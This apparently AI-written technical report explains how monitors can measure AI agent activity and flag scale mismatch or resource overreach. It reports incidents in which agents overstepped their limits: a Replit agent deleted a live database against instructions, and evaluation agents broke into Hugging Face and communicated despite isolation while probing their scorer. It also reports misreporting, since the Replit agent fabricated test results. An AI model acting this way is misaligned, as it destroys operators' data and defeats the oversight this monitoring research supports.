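# Scale Mismatch and Resource Overreach in AI Agents: Detecting Activity Far Beyond What a Task Requires

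## How an agent's activity is counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search the web, query a database, run shell commands or send messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition and adopts one much like this. Because an agent chooses its own steps, nobody fixes in advance how much it will do. It usually does roughly what the work needs, but occasionally it does far more. For example, it may make thousands of database queries for a job that needed fifty (a scale mismatch), or read a whole customer table to answer a question about one customer (resource overreach). The agent may be stuck in a loop, following hostile instructions that someone covertly gave it, or doing something that nobody asked for.

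A monitor, meaning a program or person that watches agents at work, has to count an agent's activity before it can judge whether that activity is excessive. There are several ways to count it, and they often give different results.

### The loop and its records

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. Most agents follow the same cycle. The agent's software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model as tokens, which are integers that each stand for a short piece of text. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model returns a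 final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

The first two things to count are model calls and tool calls (requests to something outside the model). A run is one attempt at one declared task, from start to finish or interruption. The declared task is the work someone asked the agent to do, as recorded where the monitor can read it.

The monitor works from telemetry, the records that software emits as it runs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, has conventions for AI systems that are still in development. They describe what to record in a span, which is a timed record of one operation. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a tool call includes the tool's name and a call identifier, and the span for a model call includes the numbers of input, output and cached tokens. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's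 name, identifier and version, the conversation and the data source used.

A tool call's arguments and result are optional fields, off by default because they may contain sensitive data. A monitor on default settings can therefore show that an agent called an order-lookup tool 400 times without showing which orders it looked up. Recording the size of each result is a useful compromise because it reveals little of the content. Anthropic's monitoring reference for Cowork, one of its agent products, lists a field for result size in bytes.

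How much of a run a monitor can reconstruct also depends on who operates the monitor. A company that runs its own agent can usually link each call to a run. Anthropic only supplies the model for most of its customers' agents. It reports that it cannot reliably group their requests into sessions, so it studied individual tool calls. A sample of individual calls over-represents agents that make many calls, and it cannot be used to count the calls in any one run.

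### Units of activity

Tool calls are the simplest unit of agent activity to count. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 4,641 requests through ten agent applications and counted 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or about 14 model calls and 25 tool calls per request. The applications range from answering questions about documents to automated machine-learning research, so these averages probably describe none of them well. But the two averages differ enough that a limit on "calls" has to specify whether it covers model calls, tool calls or both.

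Tool calls are an unreliable measure of an agent's activity because they vary so much in size. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) follows an agent that had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography of 27 entries. In one step, the agent ran a short program that looped over titles and looked each one up at Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The agent's log shows this step as one action, but a count of web requests could show as many as 27, and a count of distinct hosts would show one. The AgentSpy tool records activity at the level of the operating system, including every process the agent starts, so it can detect which files a script reads and which hosts it contacts, unlike a monitor that reads only the agent's log.

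Rows and files read measure data, and are more useful than call counts when the concern is what the agent has seen. Distinct resources measure breadth, meaning how many different files, tables, customers or hosts the run touched. An agent that reads one file 200 times has the same read count as an agent that reads 200 files once each, but the first pattern suggests that the agent is stuck and the second suggests a sweep through the directory. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on software-repair tasks and found that, for several of the more expensive models, around half of all file actions repeated an action on the same file. For those models, a raw count of file actions would overstate breadth by roughly a factor of two.

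Some agents start other agents, or subagents, and hand them parts of the work. The number running at once is worth tracking because it sets how fast everything else can grow. Their calls also have to go on the parent's account. Otherwise a run can show a single tool call, the one that started the subagent, and hide several hundred beneath it. Anthropic's telemetry for Claude Code, its coding agent, nests the subagent's calls under that one call in the parent's trace, so a monitor can add them up. (How subagents should share a budget is a question about limits.)

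Every resource has a price, so all of an agent's activity could be counted in money, but the total can hide where the activity was. In one research application, Chang and colleagues estimated that the rented machines on which the agent ran its experiments made up over 99% of the cost per request, so someone watching only the model bill would have missed nearly all the spending. Such machines also cost money while they wait for the model to reply, so the bill can rise even when there is no activity.

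Tokens are the easiest number to get because model providers already meter them, but they are a poor count of actions. In a small test with one 8-billion-parameter model on a simulated shopping site, *Agent-Omit* (2026) found that actions made up 2.7% of the agent's tokens, the model's reasoning 45.1%, and the site's responses 52.2%. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) likewise found that long runs and large accumulated contexts are related but distinct, because some work takes many small steps and other work takes a few steps that each add a lot of text.

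Tool calls and distinct resources, counted together, seem the better starting point for judging whether an agent is doing more than its task requires. Tokens and money mostly measure what the run costs.

### Per run, per hour, per item of work

A count of an agent's activity means little without a unit to divide it by. The monitor can measure activity per run, per hour, or per item of work, such as a ticket, an invoice, or a customer record.

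A hypothetical agent answers support tickets in batches. On an ordinary day, its run covers 20 tickets, takes two hours and uses 240 tool calls. The table compares that day with three others.

| Day | Tickets | Duration | Calls per run | Calls per hour | Calls per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 2 h | 240 | 120 | 12 |
| Large batch | 100 | 10 h | **1,200** | 120 | 12 |
| Parallel work | 20 | 24 min | 240 | **600** | 12 |
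| Few tickets | 4 | 2 h | 240 | 120 | **60** |

Each of the three days is five times the ordinary figure on one measure and normal on the other two. On the large-batch day, the operator handed over more work at once. On the parallel day, the agent handled several tickets at the same time and finished early. Only the last day has activity that the amount of work does not explain, and a monitor that tracked just totals and hourly pace would not have flagged it.

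The per-run figure depends on how the operator divides the work into runs, which can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. The hourly figure depends on how fast the agent works and how long it waits. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code (the time from when the agent starts work to when it stops for any reason) lasted around 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes at the peak in early January 2026. An agent that makes ten calls in 45 seconds and then stops has a rate of 800 calls an hour, even though it made only ten. Idle time distorts the hourly figure in the other direction. In the production systems that Chang and colleagues traced, sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps, which lowers the hourly average even if the agent was very fast while active.

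Calls per item comes closest to measuring whether an agent's activity is out of proportion to its task. It is also the most demanding measure, because the monitor has to know how many items there were and assume that they were alike. Four tickets might take 60 calls each because they were all difficult.

### Why tokens grow faster than actions

Suppose the first prompt is L tokens long and each round of the loop adds g tokens, made up of the model's output and the tool's result. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software sends the whole history again each time. The first call reads L tokens, the second L + g, the third L + 2g, and call number k reads L + (k − 1)g. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) gives the more general form, in which each step may add a different amount. Summed over n calls, the total input is

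n·L + g·n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent's first call uses L = 10,000 input tokens and each later call uses g = 2,000 more than the one before. A run of 20 calls then uses 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 input tokens, and a run of 40 calls uses 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,960,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the tokens by about 3.4, so a jump in tokens overstates the jump in actions. This multiple approaches four as runs get longer.

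How much this adds to the bill depends on caching. If a new prompt begins with exactly the text of the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and charge less for it. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) puts the reduced price at about a tenth of the normal one, and reports a run that processed 7.4 million fresh tokens (those the model handled for the first time, plus its output) and read 749.7 million from the cache. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the input-token field should include cached tokens, so a monitor that reads only that field would record one very large total for such a run, with no indication that nearly all of it was re-reading. The monitor also has to read the field that counts cache reads to separate the two.

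The next table shows the worked example at the one-tenth price, assuming perfect caching and excluding charges for output and cache writes.

| Model calls | Total input tokens | Fresh input tokens | Cost, in fresh-token equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 28,000 | 44,200 |
| 20 | 580,000 | 48,000 | 101,200 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 88,000 | 275,200 |
| 80 | 7,120,000 | 168,000 | 863,200 |

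Doubling the number of calls from 20 to 40 multiplies total input by 3.4, cost by 2.7 and fresh input by 1.8. Fresh input follows the number of actions most closely, so a monitor that has only token counts should probably use it. Caching does not always work this well. Chang and colleagues saw hit rates of up to 99% in Claude Code, but 1% or lower in a research application that rearranged its context at every turn.

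The formula also assumes that the history only grows. Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a threshold, as Bolin explains, so the input per call drops and then starts to climb again. If the software holds the context to a fixed size, total input rises linearly with the number of calls. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares this with re-sending everything, for turns of 500 tokens and a fixed context of 4,000. Re-sending everything uses about 6 times as many input tokens over 100 turns, and about 13 times as many over 200. A change in how the software manages context can therefore change token totals severalfold while the agent does the same work.

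A single large result has a similar effect. Suppose the fifth call in the 40-call run returns an extra 50,000 tokens, perhaps because the agent opened a long file. Those tokens are included in the input of each of the remaining 35 calls, which adds 1,750,000 tokens and nearly doubles the total, even though the agent takes no extra actions. If the agent opened the same file after call 38, it would add 100,000 tokens. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting token use during a run, therefore has to predict both the number of future calls and the length of their inputs.

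### Where the declared task comes from

To judge whether activity is excessive, a monitor compares the count with the declared task, which it receives as a ticket, a user's prompt or an instruction from a parent agent. A ticket is the easiest to use because it often names the customer or records concerned. Prompts are looser and can change during the task, so the monitor has to read later messages too. Anthropic attributes 13% of the occasions on which Claude Code stopped on its own to clarifying vague or incomplete requests, and 5% of human interruptions to changes in requirements mid-task. An instruction from a parent agent is itself model output, and a subagent can follow it faithfully even when the parent has already departed from its task, so the monitor needs to trace the work back to a person's request. Sometimes the monitor has no task text, because Claude Code's traces redact the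 user's prompt unless an administrator chooses to include it, and the agent description in OpenTelemetry's conventions gives a general role, such as "Helps with math problems", rather than a specific task. Without a usable declared task, the monitor can't divide the count by the number of items requested, check which records were in scope or tell when the agent continued past the end of the work. It can still compare the run with the agent's past runs, but that won't reveal a problem if those were excessive too.

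## What it means for activity to be out of proportion to a task

A monitor that has a usable declared task can check a run in two ways. It can compare the amount of activity with a forecast, and activity far above the forecast is a scale mismatch. It can also compare what the agent used with what the task needed, and anything unneeded is resource overreach. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

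### Scale mismatch as a ratio

The expected volume is the monitor's forecast of a run's activity, stated as a range. If A is the observed activity and U is the upper end of the range, the scale ratio is

R = A / U

An agent that makes 5,000 database queries for a job that should take between 30 and 80 has a ratio of 62.5.

A ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of a scale mismatch. If the monitor sets U so that 95% of legitimate runs stay below it, the other 5% will exceed it. A run counts as a scale mismatch only if its ratio is far above 1, and the operator has to decide how far. The examples below use 10, a threshold chosen for convenience, not an established one.

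The formula divides by the upper end of the range, not the average, because tasks with the same average can vary by very different amounts. Suppose entering an invoice and tracing a fault both average 50 calls, but the invoice nearly always takes 40 to 60 while the fault takes anywhere from 5 to 400. A run of 300 calls is six times the average for either task, but its scale ratio is 5 for the invoice and 0.75 for the fault, where 300 calls is not unusual.

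Ratios mislead when the numbers are small. A lookup that should take at most 2 calls and takes 20 has a ratio of 10, but 18 extra calls are rarely worth investigating. A data migration that should take at most 20,000 calls and takes 60,000 has a ratio of only 3, but 40,000 calls are unexplained. A monitor should therefore report the excess, A − U, next to the ratio. If U is zero, as for an agent that should never send email, the ratio is undefined and a single call is enough to raise an alarm.

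Each unit of activity has its own ratio, so a run can make a normal number of calls but read far more rows or spend far more money than normal. Because the total only grows during a run, the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the ratio crosses the threshold.

### Resource overreach

Resource overreach is the use of data, permissions, computing power or money that the declared task does not need, regardless of how many calls the agent makes. For example, an agent might answer a question about one customer by reading a table of 80,000 customers. It makes only one query, well within any forecast of its calls, but reads 79,999 rows it does not need. An agent can also start a cryptocurrency miner on its operator's machines with one tool call, and the miner could then run for weeks.

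An agent can overreach without breaking an access rule. In a test, Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, persuaded a company's internal coding assistant to copy sensitive repositories to an outside account, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The assistant had permission to read the repositories, and the company had approved the site that hosted the account.

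In this definition, what a task "needs" has to mean what a competent worker would have had reason to use, given what they knew at the time. If it meant only what proved necessary in hindsight, nearly every run would count as out of proportion, because an agent looking for a bug, for example, opens files that turn out to be irrelevant. Applying the definition this way takes some judgement about what counts as a good reason.

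A scale mismatch can also occur without overreach. Suppose an operator expects an audit to find about 200 discrepancies, but it finds 20,000, and the agent has to examine each one. The run far exceeds the forecast because the forecast was wrong, but the agent uses only what the task requires.

### Typical volume and necessary volume

There are two standards for how much activity a task should involve. Typical volume is the amount of activity in past runs of similar tasks. Necessary volume is the least activity the agent needs to complete the task. The same run can be excessive by one standard but not by the other.

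A hypothetical agent answers questions about orders. Each of its past runs took 30 to 40 calls because it pages through long lists instead of searching.

| Question | Calls made | Typical | Necessary | Verdict by typical volume | Verdict by necessary volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of one order | 35 | 30–40 | 2 | Normal | 17.5 times too many |
| Errors in a customer's 400 orders | 401 | 30–40 | 401 | 10 times the upper end | Exactly right |

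A monitor that relies on past runs would pass the wasteful run and flag the efficient one. Wasteful runs are probably common, judging by how often the agents Bai and colleagues studied reread the same file. Some of that rereading is sensible, for example after an edit, but probably not all of it.

Necessary volume is the better standard in principle, but nobody can observe it directly. If an agent once completed a task in 12 calls, the necessary volume is at most 12, but further runs cannot prove that 11 would have been too few. Necessary volume also depends on the available tools. An agent with a bulk-export tool may need one call where an agent without it needs 400.

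Whether activity seems out of proportion also depends on the unit of measurement, because the approach with the fewest calls may not use the least data. The agent with the question about one customer could look up the customer's number and then read that one record, which takes two calls but uses very little data. Reading the whole table takes only one call, so a monitor that rewarded agents for making fewer calls would push them towards overreach.

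In practice most forecasts start from typical volume, since a monitor can measure it, and then adjust for the size of the task.

### From high volume to a verdict on the agent

An alarm about scale depends on an argument with three premises:

1. The declared task bounds the amount of work needed.
2. This run is far above that bound.
3. The declared task covers everything that anyone asked the agent to do.
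4. So the agent is either doing the task badly or doing something else.

If the premises are true, the extra activity cannot have served anything that anyone requested, and the conclusion follows. The argument can fail only if a premise is false.

Some tasks need a predictable amount of work. "Refund order 4417" takes a handful of calls however things turn out. For many other tasks, the amount of work needed becomes clear only afterwards. An agent explaining a failing build may find the cause in the third file or the three-hundredth. An agent checking whether any of 10,000 contracts contains a certain clause can stop at the first match, but it must read all 10,000 to answer no. Still other tasks, such as "keep improving the sales forecast", have no natural end. For both kinds of task, the operator has to decide how much effort the result justifies. Exceeding that limit is a good reason to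 stop the agent but weak evidence that it is misbehaving.

Whether a run is far above the bound depends on what the monitor counts. Counting tokens exaggerates the excess because tokens grow faster than calls, and a per-run count rises with the size of the batch. Software beneath the agent can also inflate the count. If the agent, its tool and the network library each make up to four attempts at a failing request, one intended request can become 64.

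The activity must also be the agent's own. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker took over a cloud identity and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. If an agent had been working under that identity, a monitor that counted requests by identity would have attributed all of them to the agent.

The declared task often leaves out work that the agent was legitimately asked to do. For example, a ticket may describe a one-line price change while the operator's standing instructions require 1,200 tests after every change. A user may also widen the job in a later message that the monitor never reads. The solution in these cases is to correct the task record rather than the agent.

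Instructions hidden in a web page or document are harder to classify. They can look to the agent like another request, but they don't come from anyone with authority over it. The premise should therefore cover only requests from people entitled to direct the agent. Otherwise, extra work caused by a successful manipulation would qualify as legitimate.

Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion is broad, because "doing the task badly" covers both an agent stuck in a loop and one that only wastes resources by checking a correct answer five times.

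### Rival causes

A high volume of activity does not by itself show what caused it. The table lists the main explanations and the kind of evidence that could distinguish between them.

| Cause | What the record tends to show | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop or fault | The same call or the same error, over and over | Few distinct resources for the number of calls |
| Manipulation from outside | A change of direction after the agent reads a page, message or file | Text in that material that matches the new activity |
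| A different goal | Varied calls that make progress on something nobody requested | Results for which the declared task has no use |
| Understated task | Steady, successful calls on the right subject | A person with authority confirms the larger job |
| Someone else using the agent's identity | Calls that match no run | Their absence from the agent's own log |

These patterns overlap. A manipulated agent can get stuck in a loop, and an agent pursuing an undeclared goal may make calls that look like thorough work on its declared one.

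Security advice tends to put hostile explanations first. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) tells security teams to watch for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens as possible signs of prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in text that a model reads) or of an attempt to overload the service. That is reasonable for teams looking for attackers, but no attacker was behind the runaway agent described in Mandiant's next edition.

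### The definitions applied to real incidents

A much-repeated case about an accounting agent comes from the September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, a little over $3 a call, and disrupted live business transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a retelling on an AI company's website, adds that the agent's task was to reconcile anomalies in a ledger and that the trouble began when a tool failed on a corrupted value.

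Neither account includes the task forecast needed to calculate the exact ratio, but the ratio exceeds 10 unless the operator expected more than 1,500 calls. The total alone does not show that the activity was out of proportion, because a ledger with 15,000 anomalies might have needed 15,000 calls. The report of a loop rules that out, and a monitor could have detected the loop by counting how many different records the agent touched.

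The agent also overreached, at least in its use of money and computing power. Churchill argues that it overreached in permissions too, because it could write directly to billing databases when the job required only reading ledgers and perhaps proposing changes. If so, the operator shares the blame, since an agent can only overuse permissions that somebody granted. Neither Churchill nor Help Net Security explains how anyone noticed the problem.

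An agent's spending can be out of proportion to its task even if it makes few calls. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, 2026) reports that an agent set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours in May 2026. "Oversized" suggests that the machines were too big for the job, so the number of calls may have looked ordinary. The article, published by the software news site InfoQ, adds that a call to create a machine appears in the logs of Amazon's cloud within minutes, while the cost takes about a day to reach the billing data. With a delay like that, a monitor that watched only the bill would have learned of the accounting agent's $50,000 long after the loop had finished.

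The largest incident of 2026 was slower and involved more agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cohesity, a data-protection vendor, counts roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That is more than the accounting agent's reported minimum, but it averages only about 163 actions an hour. A limit of 1,000 actions an hour would have stopped the accounting agent within about four minutes, but would not have affected the Hugging Face attack at its average pace.

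METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. If Cohesity's 17,600 actions were spread evenly over 700 agents, each took about 25, which is also the average number of tool calls per request in the applications that Chang and colleagues measured. This figure is rough because the two counts may not cover the same activity. But it suggests that a monitor judging each agent separately could have found no scale mismatch in the attack, and that the excess would appear only when the monitor added the agents' actions together.

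The same agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The expected volume was zero, so even the first message was out of proportion, and no forecast was needed to recognize that.

The case also shows that it can be hard to say what counts as a different goal. The agents' declared task was a hacking exercise, so a lot of probing was normal, and the attack stood out because of its target. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, a goal that departed from the task but grew out of it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

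Some of the worst damage agents cause involves almost no activity. In 2026, Business Insider reported that a coding agent had deleted the database of a startup, PocketOS. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites that report as evidence that agents can destroy production databases and their backups in seconds. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with one command, according to the security vendor WitnessAI. It did so during a freeze on changes and against explicit instructions, then fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion.

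A single command falls within almost any forecast of total calls, so no threshold on that total would have caught the deletion. It was still resource overreach, because the task did not require the power to destroy data. A monitor that counted destructive commands separately, with an expected count of zero, could have detected it, but would have saved the data only by checking the command before the agent ran it.

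### Measuring excess in coding agents

We know from incidents that excess happens, but not how often. Do and colleagues measured its frequency in coding agents with a benchmark of about 7,400 samples built from real software projects. The benchmark covers 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including resource exhaustion, which they define as excessive consumption of computing resources. This definition falls somewhere between scale mismatch and resource overreach.

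A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classifies each run using the task and the full log. It returns 1 if the agent consumed resources "beyond reasonable bounds for the given task" and 0 if not. Its instructions list examples, including endless loops, repeated identical failures, very large files, and too many steps for a simple task, but set no numerical limits.

The table shows how often the judge flagged four of the ten combinations of agent software and model that the researchers tested. The tasks were writing code, managing files, and running or testing existing code.

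| Agent software and model | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 4.83% | 7.50% | 15.00% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | **35.17%** | 5.50% | 1.00% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | **0.00%** | 1.50% | **19.00%** |

These models date from 2025, so current rates may be quite different. The differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. GPT-5 had a rate of 1% in one agent program and 35% in another on the same kind of task, so the software around the model matters a great deal. Do and colleagues noticed that Agno often reruns files after intermediate edits. Claude Code had the lowest rate of all ten combinations at writing code and the highest at running and testing it. A forecast made for one agent on one kind of task could therefore be badly wrong for a different agent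 or task.

A low flag rate is not always a good sign, because an agent that gives up early uses few resources. Agno with GPT-5 was flagged in only 1% of running and testing tasks, but it failed to do what the user asked in 98% of them, compared with 0.5% for Claude Code.

The researchers also gave agents narrower tools and written rules about staying within the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, these changes cut average misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. Resource exhaustion hardly changed, rising from 6.89% to 7.67% in smolagents and falling from 14.44% to 13.22% in OpenHands. Do and colleagues say this is because their tools make edits more precise, whereas resource exhaustion comes from how agents execute code.

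### Can anyone judge "excessive" consistently?

To check the judge, three people labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority view with the judge's. On resource exhaustion they agreed in 93.5% of runs, which sounds reassuring. But when nearly every run is fine, two raters who both usually answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

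κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater answers "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For resource exhaustion, the judge's kappa was −0.02.

If the published figures all refer to the same 200 runs, they are enough to work out which runs were flagged by the judge and which by the people, at least in number. Agreement of 93.5% means 13 disagreements. Since most runs were fine, kappa can be negative with so few disagreements only if the judge and the people flagged none of the same runs. Do and colleagues also tested two other models as judges, and those models' scores leave only one possibility, which is that the people flagged 3 runs and Gemini flagged 10 others. A judge that answered "no" every time would have agreed with the people on 197 runs, or 98.5%.

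Do and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of violations, and they are right that a few disagreements can lower it. But three positive cases are far too few to show whether the judge works, and every rate in the table above depends on the judge. Most of the disagreements were in runs with exceptionally long logs, where a scale mismatch is most likely. The researchers suspect that the judge fails to keep an accurate running total in these runs.

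Part of the problem may be that the judge and the human labelers used different standards. The labelers had to mark ambiguous runs as acceptable, but the judge's instructions contain no such rule. The judge could also flag a run for using too many tokens for the task's complexity, which was not on the labelers' list of evidence.

A simple program could check several items on that list, such as whether the agent reached its step limit or repeated the same failing command. Two people with the same log should rarely disagree about those items. They are much more likely to disagree about whether 60 steps was too many for a moderately difficult task, because each has to estimate how many the task should have taken.

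The scale ratio removes that source of disagreement by making the forecast explicit. Anyone with the same log, unit and U will calculate the same R. A bad forecast may lead them all to the same wrong verdict, but they can see which number to dispute. The monitor should record U before the run starts, because someone who sets it after seeing 15,000 calls will find it hard not to choose a number that fits the verdict they have already reached.

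## Estimating how many actions and tokens a task should take

The scale ratio is only as accurate as U, the upper end of the expected volume. A monitor can estimate U by counting the steps the task requires, looking at past runs, using figures from a similar agent, asking the agent, or training a model that revises its forecast during the run.

Whichever method it uses, the monitor needs the upper end of the range more than the average, because agent activity is usually skewed, with most runs modest and a few very large. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found an extreme example in tool running times. With Claude, calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of tool calls but 92% of total tool time.

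The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve, is a convenient model of skewed activity. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, the average is 1.65 times the median. If a monitor forecast that average perfectly and used it as U, 31% of legitimate runs would still exceed U.

### Counting from the task's structure

For some tasks, the monitor can add up the calls the work requires. Suppose an agent has to enter 200 invoices. Each takes 3 calls: one to read the invoice, one to check it against the purchase order and one to enter it. About 10 will be exceptions, perhaps because the order number is missing, and will take 6 extra calls each. Logging in, loading the supplier list and writing a closing summary take another 20 calls.

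200 × 3 + 10 × 6 + 20 = 680

The method needs the number of items and the steps for each, but hardly any history, so it works on an agent's first day. The forecast also scales with the size of the job, and comes to 1,340 calls for 400 invoices with 20 exceptions. Because the method counts the steps that the work requires, the forecast stays close to the necessary volume and isn't inflated by an agent's past waste.

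But 680 is a central estimate, and the upper end depends mostly on the exceptions.

| Exceptions | Total calls | When this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 680 | An average batch |
| 15 | 710 | An unlucky batch, if exceptions are independent |
| 80 | 1,100 | A large supplier changes its invoice layout |
| 200 | 1,820 | Every invoice is an exception |

If each invoice independently has a 5% chance of being an exception, about 95% of batches contain 15 or fewer, which puts U at 710. But exceptions often share a cause, and a monitor that assumed independence would give the 1,100-call batch a ratio of 1.5 even though the agent did nothing wrong. Basing U on the number of exceptions in the worst legitimate batches on record is safer.

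Converting calls into tokens adds another uncertainty, because the total depends on how the operator divides the calls into runs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first call in a run reads 10,000 input tokens and each later call reads 2,000 more than the one before. An agent that makes all 680 calls in one run then reads about 469 million input tokens, while ten runs of 68 calls read about 52 million in total. The monitor should therefore forecast calls first, and forecast tokens only when it has information about how the operator will divide the work.

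A structural count can also be too high. An agent that writes a short script might process all 200 invoices in a handful of tool calls. The high count would not cause a false alarm, but with U at 710 the agent could make several hundred unexplained calls before the monitor flagged them.

An operator can't estimate a task's size by counting steps when nobody can list them in advance, as when the task is to find out why a build is failing. The operator might instead ask an expert to estimate the size of the job. Bai and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that experts had sorted by how long a professional developer would need. The rank correlation between the experts' ratings and the tokens that agents used was 0.32 (0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement). Of the problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens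 than the average problem rated over an hour, and 11.1% of the problems rated over an hour used fewer tokens than the average one rated under 15 minutes. Expert ratings can separate big jobs from small ones on average, but they predict token use too weakly to set a limit for a single run.

### Quantiles of past runs

When the steps are unknown, the monitor can collect the agent's finished runs of the same kind of task and set U to the number of calls that 95% or 99% of them stayed below. This method requires no assumption about how the call counts are distributed.

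This method needs enough past runs to keep false alarms rare. If the next run is of the same kind as the n past runs, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest. Even with U set at the highest past count, the monitor needs 19 past runs to bring the false alarm rate down to 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%.

Bai and colleagues had eight models each attempt every SWE-bench Verified problem four times. They report that runs on the same problem differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, and that for a given model and problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest.

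These figures are compatible because 30 is an extreme and 2 is an average. If 499 problems had a ratio of 1.94 and one had a ratio of 30, the average would be 2.0. An operator who relied only on the extreme would set U far too high for most tasks, while relying only on the average would leave them unprepared for the rare run with a much higher ratio.

Together, the figures suggest that a few tasks vary far more from run to run than the rest, provided both figures compare runs by the same model. The largest and smallest of four draws from a lognormal distribution typically differ by a factor of two if the standard deviation of the logarithm is about a third. With that spread, a 30-fold difference would practically never occur. Bai and colleagues also found that the expensive problems varied most from run to run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, attributes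 such variation to occasional high-cost branches, which arise from randomness in the model's output, the path the agent explores and attempts at repair.

Four runs of one task are too few to reveal a tail like this, so the monitor has to pool runs from similar tasks. Deciding how widely to pool takes judgement. If the monitor groups order lookups with fault investigations, the investigations will determine U, and an agent could turn a 2-call lookup into 300 calls without exceeding U. If the groups are too narrow, none of them will have enough runs.

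Past runs also include waste, which tends to raise the upper quantiles most. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more in the more expensive attempts at a problem, while accuracy levelled off.

Failed runs are harder to handle. All eight models failed on 100 of the problems, and they generally used more tokens on these than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Leaving out failed runs makes U too low for difficult but legitimate tasks, but keeping them all lets loops and faults raise U for other runs. A reasonable compromise is to remove only the runs that a person has confirmed as faulty.

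### Standard deviations and skewed data

Many monitoring tools use standard deviations instead of quantiles. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, then sending a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alert at 3. It also suggests starting thresholds of 5 times the session average for reasoning tokens, 3 times the baseline rate for tool calls, and 2 times the historical average for the cost of work shared among several agents.

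Weeks are an odd unit for specifying how much data is enough, because agents work at very different rates. In four weeks, an agent that runs 50 times a day produces 1,400 runs, while one that closes the monthly accounts may run only once.

The thresholds of 2 and 3 standard deviations come from the normal distribution, in which only 0.13% of values lie more than 3 standard deviations above the average. Skewed data behaves differently. Take a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1. Its average is 1.65 and its standard deviation is 2.16, so the critical threshold is

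1.65 + 3 × 2.16 = 8.13

The logarithm of 8.13 is 2.10, and 1.8% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.10 standard deviations above its average. The critical alert would therefore flag 1.8% of legitimate runs, about 14 times as many as the normal distribution implies. An agent that completes 1,000 runs a day would trigger 18 false alarms daily instead of one or two.

The next table applies several thresholds to the same distribution.

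| Threshold | Multiple of the median run | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the average | 3.3 | 11.6% |
| 3 times the average | 4.9 | 5.5% |
| Average + 2 standard deviations | 6.0 | 3.7% |
| Average + 3 standard deviations | 8.1 | **1.8%** |
| 5 times the average | 8.2 | 1.7% |
| 99th percentile | 10.2 | 1.0% |
| 3 standard deviations, measured on logarithms | 20.1 | 0.13% |

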